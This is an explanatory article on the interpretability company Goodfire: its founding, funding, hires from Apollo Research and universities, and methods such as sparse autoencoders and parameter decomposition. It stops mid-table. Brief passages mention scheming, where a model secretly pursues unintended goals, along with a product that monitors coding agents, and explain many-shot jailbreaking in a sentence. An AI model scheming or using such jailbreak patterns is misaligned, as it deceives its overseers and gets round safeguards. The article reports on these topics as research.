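# How Goodfire recruited its interpretability researchers

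## Goodfire's founding and first researchers, 2024 to spring 2025

Goodfire is a San Francisco company that studies how neural networks work internally and sells tools based on that research. Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded it in 2024. In 2025 it hired several academics and three researchers from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Those hires are relevant to where interpretability researchers now choose to work, and to the claim that Goodfire grew mainly out of other safety teams. That claim is fairly easy to check for the company's first year, because Goodfire published often and listed its authors.

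### What the company studies

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Parameters (also called weights) are the numbers a network learns in training, and they stay fixed when someone uses it. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing an input. A chatbot uses the same parameters to answer a question about tax as one about dogs, but its activations differ.

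The more common way to check a model is to run evaluations, or evals, which test what it can do or tends to do, usually by looking at its behaviour. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a 2025 podcast interview, Ho compared evals to a clinical trial, which shows how patients respond to a drug, and interpretability to the biochemistry that shows what the drug does in the body. He wanted both kinds of evidence.

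Activations are hard to read directly because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. Most of Goodfire's early publications concern sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool for separating these concepts. An SAE is a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features, ideally ones people can interpret.

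In an invented example, an activation has only three numbers, (2, 1.1, 2), and the SAE has learned five features, including "dog", with the direction (1, 0, 1), and "grass", with the direction (0, 1, 0). The SAE can approximate the activation as 2 × dog + 1 × grass = (2, 1, 2), with the other three features at zero. The remaining (0, 0.1, 0) is error, the part of the activation that the features don't capture.

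Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from September 2024, has the formal version. For an activation $x$, the SAE computes feature strengths $h$ and then a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}h + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \beta\|h\|_1$. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. To steer the model, a user changes an entry of $h$, for example by turning up "dog". The software recomputes the reconstruction and adds back the original error, and the model continues from the altered activation.

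Real SAEs are much larger. Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* (May 2025) describes one for an image generator that divides each picture into 256 patches. The SAE has 10,240 features and uses about ten of them per patch on average. Some features are general and others are oddly specific, such as those for the Oval Office and for two figures about to fight.

### The founders

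Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, a recruiting company that uses AI to match early-career applicants with employers. Ho co-founded it, and Balsam was its founding engineer and later ran its platform and machine learning teams. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, both left in 2023 because they were worried about AI risk, and Balsam then took time off to catch up on the research literature. Fast Company's *This startup wants to reprogram the mind of AI* puts Ho's departure in 2022, but Ho's own account, written at the time, supports 2023.

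In December 2023, Ho posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on the forum LessWrong, signing as Eric. He listed eleven businesses that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, including one that would make interpretability software. He argued that a company with venture capital can grow faster than a non-profit, whose size depends on its donors, and can attract people who would not otherwise work on safety. He thought it was "quite early" for interpretability software and imagined open-source packages with paid support for large customers, which is not quite what Goodfire ended up selling. He also said that he would start an organisation in the new year.

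The most substantial objection in the comments came from an Apollo Research employee whom Ho addressed as Marius. He wrote that a company may begin with a product that pays for safety research and then, when it has to choose, move its best people to the product. He argued that investors, status and growth are stronger incentives than safety, and that each step is easy to excuse at the time. He added that some recruits "only want to ship stuff". Another commenter answered that safety research is short of money, so the realistic alternative to a for-profit company is often no funding at all. Ho agreed that the business model had to fit the mission and added that culture and the choice of investors matter as well. Any researcher leaving a non-profit for Goodfire would have to weigh the risk Marius described.

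McGrath was the only founder with a research record in interpretability. According to his biography at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he was at DeepMind from 2019 to late 2023. He worked there on the internals of language models and of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess- and Go-playing system, and on the quality of training data. Contrary Research says he left Google in March 2024 to join South Park Commons, a community for technologists deciding what to do next. The biography is the more reliable source for when he stopped working at DeepMind, but he may have joined South Park Commons in March. Goodfire says he founded DeepMind's interpretability team, while Goodfire's investors say he co-founded it.

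Contrary Research reports that McGrath met his two co-founders after writing a document that matched many of their beliefs, and that he wanted to make interpretability "useful" by starting a company. It dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024.

### Money and legal form

The seed round followed within about two months. Deng (2024) announced it on 15 August 2024 in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*. Lightspeed Venture Partners led the round, and the other investors included Menlo Ventures and South Park Commons. Goodfire planned to use the $7 million to hire more engineers and researchers and to develop its core technology, which Deng described as a way for developers to debug and edit models without expensive retraining.

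Goodfire announced its $50 million Series A on 17 April 2025. Menlo Ventures led this round, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also invested. Contrary Research puts the valuation at $200 million. In *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, Goodfire said it would use the money to expand its research and develop Ember, the platform customers use to inspect and adjust a model's features.

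Anthropic had a connection with Goodfire before the company's $50 million Series A. Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think* (2025) says Menlo's seed money came from the Anthology Fund, which it runs with Anthropic, and calls the Series A Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. AIM Research's *If AI Writes All the Code Then Why Did Anthropic Invest* puts Anthropic's Series A investment at $1 million but says it also went through the fund. Menlo led the round, so it is better placed to know how Anthropic invested. If the $1 million figure is right, Anthropic supplied 2% of the round, so its name probably mattered more than its money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

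Goodfire is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In 2024, Deng described its mission as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. Goodfire's 2025 *About Us* page gives a more ambitious mission, to understand and design superintelligent AI. Ho had favoured the PBC form in his 2023 post, partly because he expected investors to avoid more unusual structures after that autumn's turmoil at OpenAI.

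In a December 2024 safety statement, Goodfire wrote that as a public benefit corporation it had a responsibility to advance AI safety and prevent misuse of its tools. It listed concrete measures: removing harmful features before release, filtering user inputs and model outputs, and letting safety researchers apply to see the removed features. But it did not commit any share of staff or money to safety research in the statement, which was the point of Apollo's warning.

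### The first research staff

The author lists of five publications show how the team grew.

| Date | Model studied | New names on the author list |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Tom McGrath, Dan Balsam, Myra Deng, Eric Ho |
| December 2024 | Llama 3.3 70B | Liv Gorton, Murat Cubuktepe, Nam Nguyen, Akshaj Jain, Thariq Shihipar |
| February 2025 | Evo 2 | Nicholas Wang |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Dron Hazra, Max Loeffler, Levon Avagyan, Mark Bissell, Owen Lewis |
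| May 2025 | SDXL-Turbo | Nick Cammarata |

The first study, which McGrath led, put an SAE behind a chat window so that people could adjust the features of Llama 3, Meta's open language model, and watch the answers change. (Goodfire had retired the demo by February 2026.) The second, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024), used a much larger Llama model and reported problems with the method. The researchers strengthened a feature for talking like a pirate while the model described the Andromeda Galaxy. At moderate strength, the style changed and most of the facts remained correct. At high strength, every factual claim was false, yet the language model that graded the answers still gave them high marks. The researchers also wrote that their SAEs capture only a fraction of what a model computes, and that making SAEs bigger would probably not be enough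 to fix this.

The other studies applied the same tool to new kinds of model. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* reports work with the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, on a model trained on DNA. The team found features that match known biology, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene, but had only early evidence that it could use them to steer the model. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* describes SAEs for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Steering R1 failed from the first word and worked only after the model had produced its usual opening, something like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

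Ho told Sequoia Capital that Lewis had previously been a senior staff research scientist at Google working on coding agents, so he came from outside interpretability. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, introduces Bissell and Deng as coming "From Palantir and Two Sigma". Presumably Bissell came from Palantir, a data analytics company, and Deng from Two Sigma, a hedge fund. Gorton was the sole author of a 2024 interpretability paper on how networks represent symmetry. One of the R1 authors was a visiting independent researcher, not an employee. The author lists do not give earlier employers for Gorton or the eight others not yet accounted for, so the lists alone are not enough to establish where most of the early staff came from.

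Cammarata is the best-known recruit of this period. At OpenAI he worked closely with Chris Olah, whom many regard as the founder of mechanistic interpretability, on early studies of "circuits", groups of features that combine into a larger computation. He also contributed to automated interpretability, in which one language model writes explanations of the parts of another. William S, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *William S's Shortform* that the method grew out of an idea of Cammarata's. Goodfire was using a variant of it by September 2024, when it had Claude label the features of Llama 3.

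He joined Goodfire between August 2024 and 17 April 2025, though no public announcement gives the exact date. In the August seed announcement, Deng quoted him praising the team as an outside expert "formerly at OpenAI". By 17 April, Menlo Ventures listed him as part of the team. He is missing from the R1 study, published two days earlier, but is first author of the image study of 27 May.

Ho attributes such moves to Goodfire's independence. He told Sequoia Capital that interpretability researchers at a large AI company mostly study its own models, while Goodfire can compare language, image and genomics models from many developers. He said many of his recruits had joined because they agreed. This is an employer's account of his recruits' motives, though the range of models in the table supports his claim about variety.

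### "OpenAI and Google DeepMind"

In the Series A announcement, Deedy Das, the Menlo Ventures partner who joined Goodfire's board, described a team "drawn from OpenAI and Google DeepMind". Goodfire wrote more loosely in the same announcement that its researchers and startup operators came "from organizations like" those two. The author lists contain sixteen people, and Menlo adds a seventeenth, Lee Sharkey, a co-founder of Apollo Research. Among these seventeen, the sources identify one person from DeepMind (McGrath), one from OpenAI (Cammarata), and one from another part of Google (Lewis). Ho and Balsam came from RippleMatch, and Deng and Bissell from finance and software.

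The description is wrong, or at least unproven, as a headcount, but it works better as a statement about reputation. The announcement credits Goodfire's researchers with pioneering SAEs for finding features, automated interpretability, and methods for drawing hidden knowledge out of AI models. The first traces back to Sharkey, the second to Cammarata and the third to McGrath. Goodfire's later company page is worded more carefully, listing "founding members of interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI" alongside engineers from several firms.

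The claim that Goodfire grew mainly out of other safety teams is about as accurate for this period. The same three men had come from interpretability or safety groups elsewhere. They brought most of the company's scientific reputation, but they were a small part of its staff, and only Sharkey came from an organisation whose purpose was AI safety. The "OpenAI and Google DeepMind" description also leaves out his background, but not those of the other two.

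## Three researchers from Apollo and parameter decomposition, 2025 to 2026

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq came to Goodfire from Apollo's interpretability team in the first half of 2025. A few months earlier, Apollo had hoped to expand that team. The three researchers brought a method called parameter decomposition, which they have kept developing since.

### Why the team left Apollo

In December 2024, Apollo was 18 months old and mainly tested AI models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Sharkey, its chief strategy officer, led the interpretability team. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) said that most interpretability research followed the same directions as the frontier AI companies. It said the field needed an organisation outside those companies to improve its methods and look for flaws in them, and that Apollo wanted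 to be that organisation. The team was already working on parameter decomposition and had encouraging results from very small networks.

Apollo needed a large funder for all this and was still looking for one. It had enough money for about nine months, and fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. The leaders also wanted to "pay less uncompetitive salaries".

Sharkey explained the move in a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*. He said Apollo's decision to concentrate on evals left his team "a bit in the lurch", though everyone agreed with it. He already admired Goodfire's work and said the company was a natural place to continue. The interviewer suggested that Goodfire's $50 million Series A must have helped, since the research needs a lot of computing power, and Sharkey agreed.

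Apollo does not seem to have published its own account. Perhaps the large funder never appeared, which would explain why Apollo changed its plans so quickly, but Sharkey did not say so.

Sharkey moved from Apollo to Goodfire between February and April 2025. A version of the team's first paper on parameter decomposition, dated 7 February, lists all its authors at Apollo, and Menlo Ventures listed him at Goodfire on 17 April. Braun and Bushnaq were at Goodfire by the time of the second paper, in June.

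Sharkey also played a small part in Goodfire's founding by introducing McGrath to Ho. He said this happened "maybe 6 months" before Apollo's decision, but the gap was probably longer. Apollo still planned to expand interpretability on 13 December 2024, so six months before the decision would be mid-June 2024 at the earliest. Contrary Research dates Goodfire's founding to June 2024, and the founders presumably met some time before that. Sharkey was speaking loosely about the timing, so the discrepancy is no reason to doubt that he introduced them.

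All three researchers had worked on the problem of superposition. Bushnaq had worked on the theory of how a network can perform more computations than it has neurons. According to MATS's profile *Lee Sharkey*, Sharkey studied SAEs as a solution to superposition at Conjecture, an AI safety company, before he co-founded Apollo. Braun co-authored Sharkey's early report on SAEs in December 2022. So when the team criticised SAEs, it was partly criticising its own earlier work.

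### Why split up the parameters?

SAEs describe a network's activations. Sharkey wanted to describe the computations that produce them, and he thought researchers should look at the parameters to do that.

In the interview he gave the example of a network that recognises cats. A researcher might find one pattern of activations for cats in one position and a second pattern for cats in another. Both patterns are real, but the network may ignore the difference and treat both as cats. It is hard to tell from activations alone which distinctions the network uses.

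Another example is the days of the week. Some networks arrange the days in a circle, so a single rotation turns any day into the next. A method based on activations might find a separate rule for each day and miss the single computation behind them all.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original network. Ideally each component does one job, and the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Sharkey compared this to recovering many small specialist networks that someone had squashed into one.

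### The first method: Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) in January 2025. They train the components to have three properties:

- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original parameters. If $\theta^*$ is the list of all the network's parameters and $P_1, \dots, P_C$ are the components, training minimises the squared difference between $\theta^*$ and $\sum_c P_c$.
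- **Minimality:** a few components are enough for each input. The researchers estimate how much each component affected the output, keep the $k$ with the largest effects, and run the network on those alone. Training pushes the result towards the original output.
- **Simplicity:** each component does as little as possible. The training penalises a component that spans many layers or has a high rank. A matrix of rank one responds to a single direction in its input and writes to a single direction in its output, while a matrix of higher rank combines several such operations.

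They tested APD on toy networks whose correct components they could work out in advance. One network squeezes five features into two dimensions, and a larger version squeezes forty into ten. APD found a component for each feature. The components pointed in almost exactly the right direction but were about 7 to 11% too short.

In a harder test, the network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron contributed to several. APD again found a component for each function. The output hardly changed when the researchers removed half of the components but kept the ones needed for that input, and the error was much larger when they removed those too. APD also worked when they spread the 50 neurons over two layers, but more of the components mixed two functions.

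APD took far too much computation to use on real models, because every component is as large as the whole network. Splitting a model with a billion parameters into a million components would require storing a quadrillion numbers. The method also often needed careful tuning to find the right answer, including the choice of $k$, the number of components to keep, which nobody would know for a real model.

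### The second method: Stochastic Parameter Decomposition

The second paper came out in June 2025, under Goodfire's name. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made two main changes to deal with these problems. (The method's initials, SPD, are confusing, because Apollo's December 2024 update had used them for the first method.)

SPD's first change is to make the parts smaller by splitting each of the network's matrices into rank-one pieces, called subcomponents. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix has a million numbers, but a rank-one piece of it needs only 2,000.

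The second change replaces the fixed number $k$. For every input, small extra networks predict the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent, from 0 (the network doesn't need it) to 1 (the network needs all of it). The researchers then test the predictions by shrinking the subcomponents by random amounts. They multiply each one by a mask $m$:

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

Here $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays whole, and one with $g = 0$ can shrink by any amount. If the predictions are right, the output should stay the same.

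Here is an invented example with one matrix and two subcomponents, $A$ and $B$:

$$W = A + B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

$A$ responds only to the first input number and $B$ only to the second. The input $(3, 0)$ gives the output $(3, 3)$, which comes entirely from $A$. The correct importances are therefore 1 for $A$ and 0 for $B$. If the random number for $B$ is 0.4, $B$'s mask is $0 + 1 \times 0.4 = 0.4$, which shrinks $B$ to 40% of its size and leaves the output at $(3, 3)$.

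Suppose the predicted importance of $A$ is wrong, at 0.2, and its random number is 0.5. The mask is $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, and the output falls to $(1.8, 1.8)$. Training penalizes this error and raises the predicted importance of $A$.

The full training objective has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{random, by layer}} + \beta_3 \sum |g|^p$$

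The first term is the same as in APD. The second measures how much the random masks change the output, and the third does the same with one layer masked at a time, which makes training less noisy. The last term penalises high importances. Without it, the method could score perfectly by giving every subcomponent the highest importance. The $\beta$s set the balance between the terms.

SPD did better than APD on the same toy networks. In this table, a perfect result is 1 in every column.

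| Toy network | APD: direction | APD: length | SPD: direction | SPD: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

SPD also worked on two kinds of network where APD had failed. One spreads 102 functions over three layers. The other has an extra matrix in the middle that passes its input on unchanged. This matrix tests for feature splitting, a known weakness of SAEs. A larger SAE tends to divide the same features into finer ones, so its size partly determines what it finds. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the two-dimensional version of the matrix but used only two, the correct number.

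In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, APD had split the neurons' output matrix into about 100 parts, while SPD treated it as a single unit. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD's split was an error caused by a badly chosen $k$. They are probably right, since SPD reproduced the network's computations more cleanly. But they had not known the correct answer for this matrix beforehand, so this result is weaker evidence than the other tests.

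SPD's results on the networks with several layers varied with the random starting point. It also found only rank-one pieces within single layers, which someone then had to group into larger mechanisms. Grouping them was easy for toy networks with known answers, but would not be for a language model.

The paper has Goodfire's name on it, but according to a footnote, Bushnaq and Braun did most of their work on it at Apollo. The team's second method was therefore already well advanced when Goodfire hired them. The authors thank Stefan Heimersheim, one of their co-authors on the APD paper, for first suggesting that they train on an early version of the random-mask test.

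### The third method: testing the worst case

The third method was the first that the team applied to a whole language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues published it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026) as adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, shortened to VPD because the initials APD were taken. The paper's four core contributors are the three researchers from Apollo and their Goodfire colleague Oliver Clive-Griffin. Bushnaq came up with the worst-case test that gives the method its name, Braun trained the language model, and Sharkey managed the project.

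Random masks can miss errors in the predicted importances. Suppose two subcomponents add 5 and −5 to the same number, and the method has given both an importance of 0. With random masks of 0.4 and 0.5, they contribute 2 and −2.5, an error of only 0.5. With masks of 1 and 0, the error is 5. VPD keeps the random masks but also searches for the masks that cause the largest error, within the limits set by the predicted importances. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, because these may combine several unrelated functions.

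The team trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and used VPD on it. DeepSeek R1, for which Goodfire had trained SAEs a year earlier, is about 10,000 times larger. VPD split 24 of the model's matrices, leaving out those that convert words to activations and back. It used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in a text.

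With all the subcomponents switched on, the decomposed model predicted text almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71 (lower is better). When the researchers kept only the subcomponents rated important, the loss rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached that level after only 8 to 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents leave out much of what it learned later.

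#### Attention layers

A language model's attention layers move information from one word to another. Each layer has several "heads" working in parallel, and researchers have usually studied them one at a time. This can be misleading, because a single computation may be spread over several heads. VPD subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer.

In the model's second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes several of the six heads attend to the words just before the current one. When the researchers removed one of the two, attention to recent words dropped sharply, while removing other subcomponents in the same matrix had little effect. Another pair directs attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks. A third connects "is" with an earlier "it", although sometimes that "it" is an unrelated one from a previous sentence.

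#### How many parts does one prediction need?

The most important result may be about a single sentence, "The princess lost her crown." After "lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Searching without worst-case masks, the researchers found a neat explanation of this prediction that used six subcomponents. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and the others detect "lost" and predict a pronoun. With these six alone, the probability of "her" rose to 0.895.

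But these six left out much of the explanation. The worst-case masks, which alter only the supposedly unimportant parts, brought the probability below 0.0005. When the researchers included these masks in the search, they needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the worst case lowered the probability to 0.443. They argue that many published explanations of this kind probably have the same problem, because researchers have rarely tested them against the worst case.

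VPD only partly passes this kind of test. The researchers measured how much the worst masks they found changed the whole model's predictions, with 0 meaning no change. The change was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for bad masks, but 25 after 160 steps. They don't think complete robustness is necessary, or even desirable, but they don't know how much is enough.

#### Comparisons and editing

The comparisons in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* mostly favour VPD. They are mainly with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. With each method trained in its usual way, VPD kept more of the model's accuracy for the same number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the methods the same training goals. The result on feature splitting is clearer. Making VPD eight times larger did not increase the number of subcomponents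 it used, while larger transcoders kept dividing their features.

The researchers also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same job with fewer side effects, and they admit they chose an easy case. So far VPD is more convincing as a way to study a small model than to change one.

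### Apollo after the move

The other two APD authors, Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, did not go to Goodfire with the team. The later papers list no new employer for either, so it is unclear where they went or how long they stayed at Apollo. Heimersheim stayed in touch, and the VPD paper thanks him too.

Apollo's later work fits Sharkey's account. *Apollo Update May 2026* describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but none for interpretability. Evals were briefly Apollo's top priority, but it now calls them its "second priority", after research into whether and why future models will scheme, because tests of today's models can't show what the next ones will do. The monitoring team sells a product called Watcher, which tracks AI coding agents and blocks dangerous actions.

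On 20 January 2026, Apollo announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Goodfire (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected AI safety to become a large market and thought it could not meet the demand as a non-profit. It raised a seed round and set up a product team separate from its researchers.

Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, is presumably the Marius who warned Ho in 2023 that safety companies tend to move their best people to the product. Apollo now faces the same risk. To guard against it, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is the first to hold that seat. Apollo also pointed out that it had openly considered becoming a company since 2023.

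In early 2025 the three researchers left a non-profit for a company with investors, but if they had stayed at Apollo, they would have been working for one within a year anyway. So Sharkey's own explanation, that Apollo no longer had a place for their research, is more convincing than the idea that they generally preferred start-ups.

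## Recruits from universities and their research, 2025 to 2026

In the months after the Apollo researchers arrived, Goodfire recruited Ekdeep Singh Lubana, Atticus Geiger and Jack Merullo, who were known for academic work on interpretability. Lubana studies how a model's internal representations change as it reads a prompt, Geiger studies how to test explanations of a network, and Merullo studies which parameters store memorised text. Lubana and Geiger were already studying these subjects when they joined, while Merullo seems to have begun studying memorisation at Goodfire.

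### Where the three came from

Goodfire does not seem to have announced when any of the three started. It named them all in a call for research fellows with a deadline of 31 October 2025, so they had joined by then.

Lubana finished a doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Michigan in 2024. He then went to Harvard's Center for Brain Science, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Ekdeep Singh Lubana*. On a January 2025 paper, his affiliations were the "CBS-NTT Program in Physics of Intelligence, Harvard University" and a laboratory at NTT Research, a company that helps fund the programme. Lubana, who also goes by Ekdeep Singh, still called himself a Harvard postdoc on Bluesky in August 2025. If that profile was up to date, he moved between August and October.

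Geiger received his doctorate in linguistics from Stanford in 2023. In October of that year he started the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, a remote non-profit, with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues) listed him there in January 2025. A year later his own website still listed him there and didn't mention Goodfire, so he may have kept the group going or just not updated the page.

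Merullo was a doctoral student at Brown University. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) listed Brown as his affiliation in June 2025. He probably moved between June and October, although an affiliation shows where someone did the work, not when they left. The paper was close to Goodfire's interests. The researchers trained an SAE on a small model, translated it into the activations of a larger model, and used the result as a starting point for the larger model's SAE. This reduced the computation by 30 to 50%.

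"Recruits from universities" describes Lubana and Merullo well but Geiger only loosely, since he ran a non-profit with "alignment" in its name. Lubana also had links to AI safety through his doctoral research, which examined how attempts to regulate AI risk could fail, such as when a model suddenly gains an ability that nobody had tested for. These hires give some support to the idea that Goodfire recruited people who care about safety, but less to the claim that it recruited from other safety teams.

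Goodfire also says that its team includes "professors on leave", but it does not name them. These three are probably not among them, since their known posts were postdoc, leader of a small research group and doctoral student. When Goodfire announced its next funding round, it described a team from "frontier labs and top research universities", which was more accurate than "OpenAI and Google DeepMind", the description it used for the Series A.

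### Lubana: how a prompt rearranges a model's concepts

Biologists often study a simple organism, such as the fruit fly, as a model system for a process it shares with more complicated ones. Lubana wants to study language models in a similar way, using tasks that are simple enough to analyse fully but still show the behaviour of interest. He presented the approach at Stanford in autumn 2025, in one of the three talks in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*.

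He argued there that researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation, and that their different answers define three levels of analysis. David Marr proposed a well-known scheme of this kind in neuroscience, separating the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Lubana's main example at Stanford was in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its prompt without any change to its parameters. He explained it at two compatible levels, partly by changes in the model's representations and partly by what an ideal learner would conclude from the same prompt, an approach called "rational analysis".

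#### The graph experiment

The work on representations comes from a Harvard study, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), on which Lubana was one of four equal lead authors. The study tested whether a prompt can change how a model arranges its representations of familiar words.

They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. A random walk produced a long list of words, each a neighbour on the grid of the one before. They gave this list to Llama 3.1 8B without describing the grid. They also tried a ring of 10 words and a honeycomb of 30.

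To see how the model represented each word, the researchers averaged the model's activations for that word over the latest 50 words of the prompt. They then plotted these averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With a short prompt the plot did not resemble the grid, but with a long one the words formed a grid in the right order. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as one would expect of two fruits. By around layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, where the researchers had put them.

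Plots can mislead, so the researchers also measured the match with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours on the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. In an invented example, apple, car and bird form a line in that order, and each activation is a single number. If the activations are 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, because the sum counts each link twice. If they are 0, 2 and 1, the energy is 2 × (4 + 1) = 10.

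The energy fell as the prompt got longer and reached its minimum shortly before the model became much better at the task. The measure of success was the total probability that the model gave to valid next words. After "car" in the example, this is the probability of "apple" plus that of "bird".

A model could also do well by looking up what had followed the same word earlier in the prompt. The researchers estimated how fast such copying would improve. With $n$ words on the graph, the chance that a given word has already appeared in a prompt of $l$ words is about

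$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l$$

For a grid of 25 words and a prompt of 50, this is 87%. The model's accuracy followed a different curve, rising slowly and then much faster after a certain point. This rules out the simplest kinds of copying, though perhaps not more complicated ones.

The change of pace came later on larger grids. Lubana suggested a comparison with percolation, in which adding links between scattered points suddenly produces one large connected cluster. The change may come once the model has seen enough links to form such a cluster. Park and colleagues call the analogy loose and say a proper test would need graphs that differ in size by a factor of at least 100.

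The days of the week were harder to rearrange. Models learn in training to represent them as a circle, as in Sharkey's example. When the researchers used a prompt that put the days on a ring in a scrambled order, the usual circle remained in the two strongest directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to predict the scrambled order.

#### Can the model use what it has learned?

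It is less clear how useful these new arrangements are. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) repeated the graph task and again found that the layout usually formed, although it sometimes appeared early and then got worse. But models had trouble using it for anything else. One version of the test put several other words between the random walk and the question, so the model could not just continue the list. The original finding about representations holds up, but it is weaker evidence that a model has learned a map it can use.

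#### Work at Goodfire

At Goodfire, Lubana has continued to work on in-context learning. He is the last author of *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, a November 2025 paper by Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues. They treat prompt examples and activation steering as two ways to change how strongly a model believes that a concept applies. Examples add evidence, while steering changes the starting belief.

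In a simplified calculation, if the odds that a concept applies start at 1 to 16 and each example doubles them, the model needs four examples to reach even odds. If steering first raises the odds to 1 to 4, it needs only two. Near even odds, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can cause a large change in behaviour. This would help explain many-shot jailbreaking, in which someone fills a prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests until the real model does the same. Lubana also used this as an example in his Stanford lecture.

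### Geiger: how to test an explanation

Sharkey's point that a model may not use a real pattern in its activations applies to the graph experiment too. As a preliminary check, Park and colleagues altered the activations along the directions in their plots, which affected the model's predictions. Geiger has spent several years developing a general theory of such checks, called causal abstraction. A researcher writes down a simple causal model of what the network might be doing, intervenes on the causal model and the network in the same way, and compares the results.

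Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. A researcher suspects that it first computes $S = a + b$ and then adds $c$. For the input (1, 2, 3), the network gives 6, but it would give 6 whatever order it added the numbers in.

The researcher therefore runs an interchange intervention. She takes a different input, (4, 5, 6), for which $S$ is 9. In her causal model, she puts this 9 into the calculation for (1, 2, 3), which gives 9 + 3 = 12. Then she does the same in the network, copying the activation she thinks stores $S$ from the (4, 5, 6) run into the (1, 2, 3) run. If the network also gives 12, her explanation passes the test. If the activation stores only $a$, the swap changes 1 to 4 and the network gives 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

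She would repeat this with many pairs of inputs and count how often the two agree. The choice of pairs matters because with (2, 1, 6) as the other input, $S$ is 3 again, and she would get the expected answer of 6 even if she swapped an activation that the network ignored. Geiger spent the last part of his Stanford lecture on this problem, using a study of how language models keep track of beliefs.

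#### When no single neuron stores the answer

The method above works only if the researcher knows where the network stores a quantity, and networks often spread one quantity over many neurons. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) is a way to find where it is stored. Suppose the same network has two neurons, $n_1 = S + c$ and $n_2 = S - c$, and reads its answer from $n_1$.

| Input | $S$ | $c$ | $n_1$ | $n_2$ |
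|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
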